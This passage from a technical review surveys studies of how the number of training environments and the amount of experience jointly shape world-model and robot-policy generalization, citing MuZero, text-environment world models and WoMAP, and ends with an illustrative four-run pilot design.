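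In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) varied both budgets with MuZero, an agent whose learned model predicts future rewards, values and actions instead of images. They trained it on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels and plotted its score on unseen levels against the number of frames played, up to 30 million. They also tested versions whose model was also trained to predict its own future latent states or to distinguish true future frames from unrelated ones.

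With 10 levels, the extra training signals barely helped. With 100 or more, they raised the score and sped up learning. On 500 levels, plain MuZero scored 0.50 out of 1 and the best version scored 0.64. One improved version reached plain MuZero's final score after 10 million frames, a third of the experience plain MuZero used. The number of transitions needed for a given score therefore depended on the training signal, and how much the signal helped depended on the number of levels. A comparison on 10 levels alone would have missed most of the benefit.

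Variety in the training data also helped only with the kind of novelty it covered. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero solved its ten training tasks 97.6 per cent of the time, but solved new tasks 26.5 per cent of the time without further practice. Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap, including that the training data were biased towards the training tasks.

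### Recent studies of both budgets

Newer work supports the view that the required experience depends on the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,000 to 160,000 recorded episodes to predict the next state in text-based environments. In three environments with fixed rules, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 episodes. In a simulated online shop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and in a collection of software tools it was still improving at 160,000.

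The world model for one of the rule-based environments, a text version of household tasks, was tested on new layouts and new types of room. Agents succeeded about as often inside the world model as in the real environment, so the model had probably learned rules that carry over. However, it did not have to discover the layouts, because it received a full description of each new room at the start.

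Li and colleagues also found that more varied behaviour in the training data can improve a model without adding episodes. They trained one model on 4,000 episodes from a single strong agent, GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. They then let other agents plan inside each model, replayed the planned actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by what those agents achieve without the model. For four agents that had supplied no training data, the average ratio was 0.83 with the first model and 0.91 with the second. For the weakest of them, GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.49 to 0.81, though this agent solved few tasks in any case.

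*WoMAP* (2025), a world model for robots that search for objects in cluttered rooms, comes closest to a full table of results by number of scenes and number of trajectories. With 50 training scenes, success rose with the number of recorded trajectories. Spreading a fixed number of trajectories over more scenes lowered success when there were only 100 or 200 trajectories, but raised it substantially when there were 500.

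This result contradicts the additive formula behind the illustrative table, in which more arrangements always help. The paper's explanation is that a model with very little data does better by learning a few scenes well. Over the whole range there was no strong link between the number of scenes and success, so an experimenter who tried only one number of trajectories could have concluded either that more scenes help or that they don't.

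Studies of robot policies, which have no world model, mostly favour varied training data over repetition. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which proposes a system for robots that keep learning after deployment, reviews this work and reports that in large experiments with human demonstrations, more diverse conditions were often worth more than repeated recordings of the same one. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies with different numbers of objects and demonstrations, and ran each for 480 trials on 16 unseen objects in an unseen environment. Performance improved steadily with the number of training objects, and policies trained on more objects needed fewer demonstrations of each. Scores levelled off towards their maximum, so an unbounded power law would have overestimated the gain from adding objects.

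These experiments all measure either task success or accuracy as one budget varies. None reports a world model's held-out prediction error for every combination of the two budgets, so experimenters have no published table to consult.

A pilot with four runs can show how the two budgets affect error near their current values. One run uses the current budgets, one has four times the transitions, one has four times the starting arrangements, and one has both increases. In the illustration, the first three runs would give errors of 0.0425, 0.0312 and 0.0345. If the two effects simply add, the fourth should give 0.0232. A much lower error would mean that increasing one budget helps more when the other also increases, as in *WoMAP*, and the experimenter should then increase them together.
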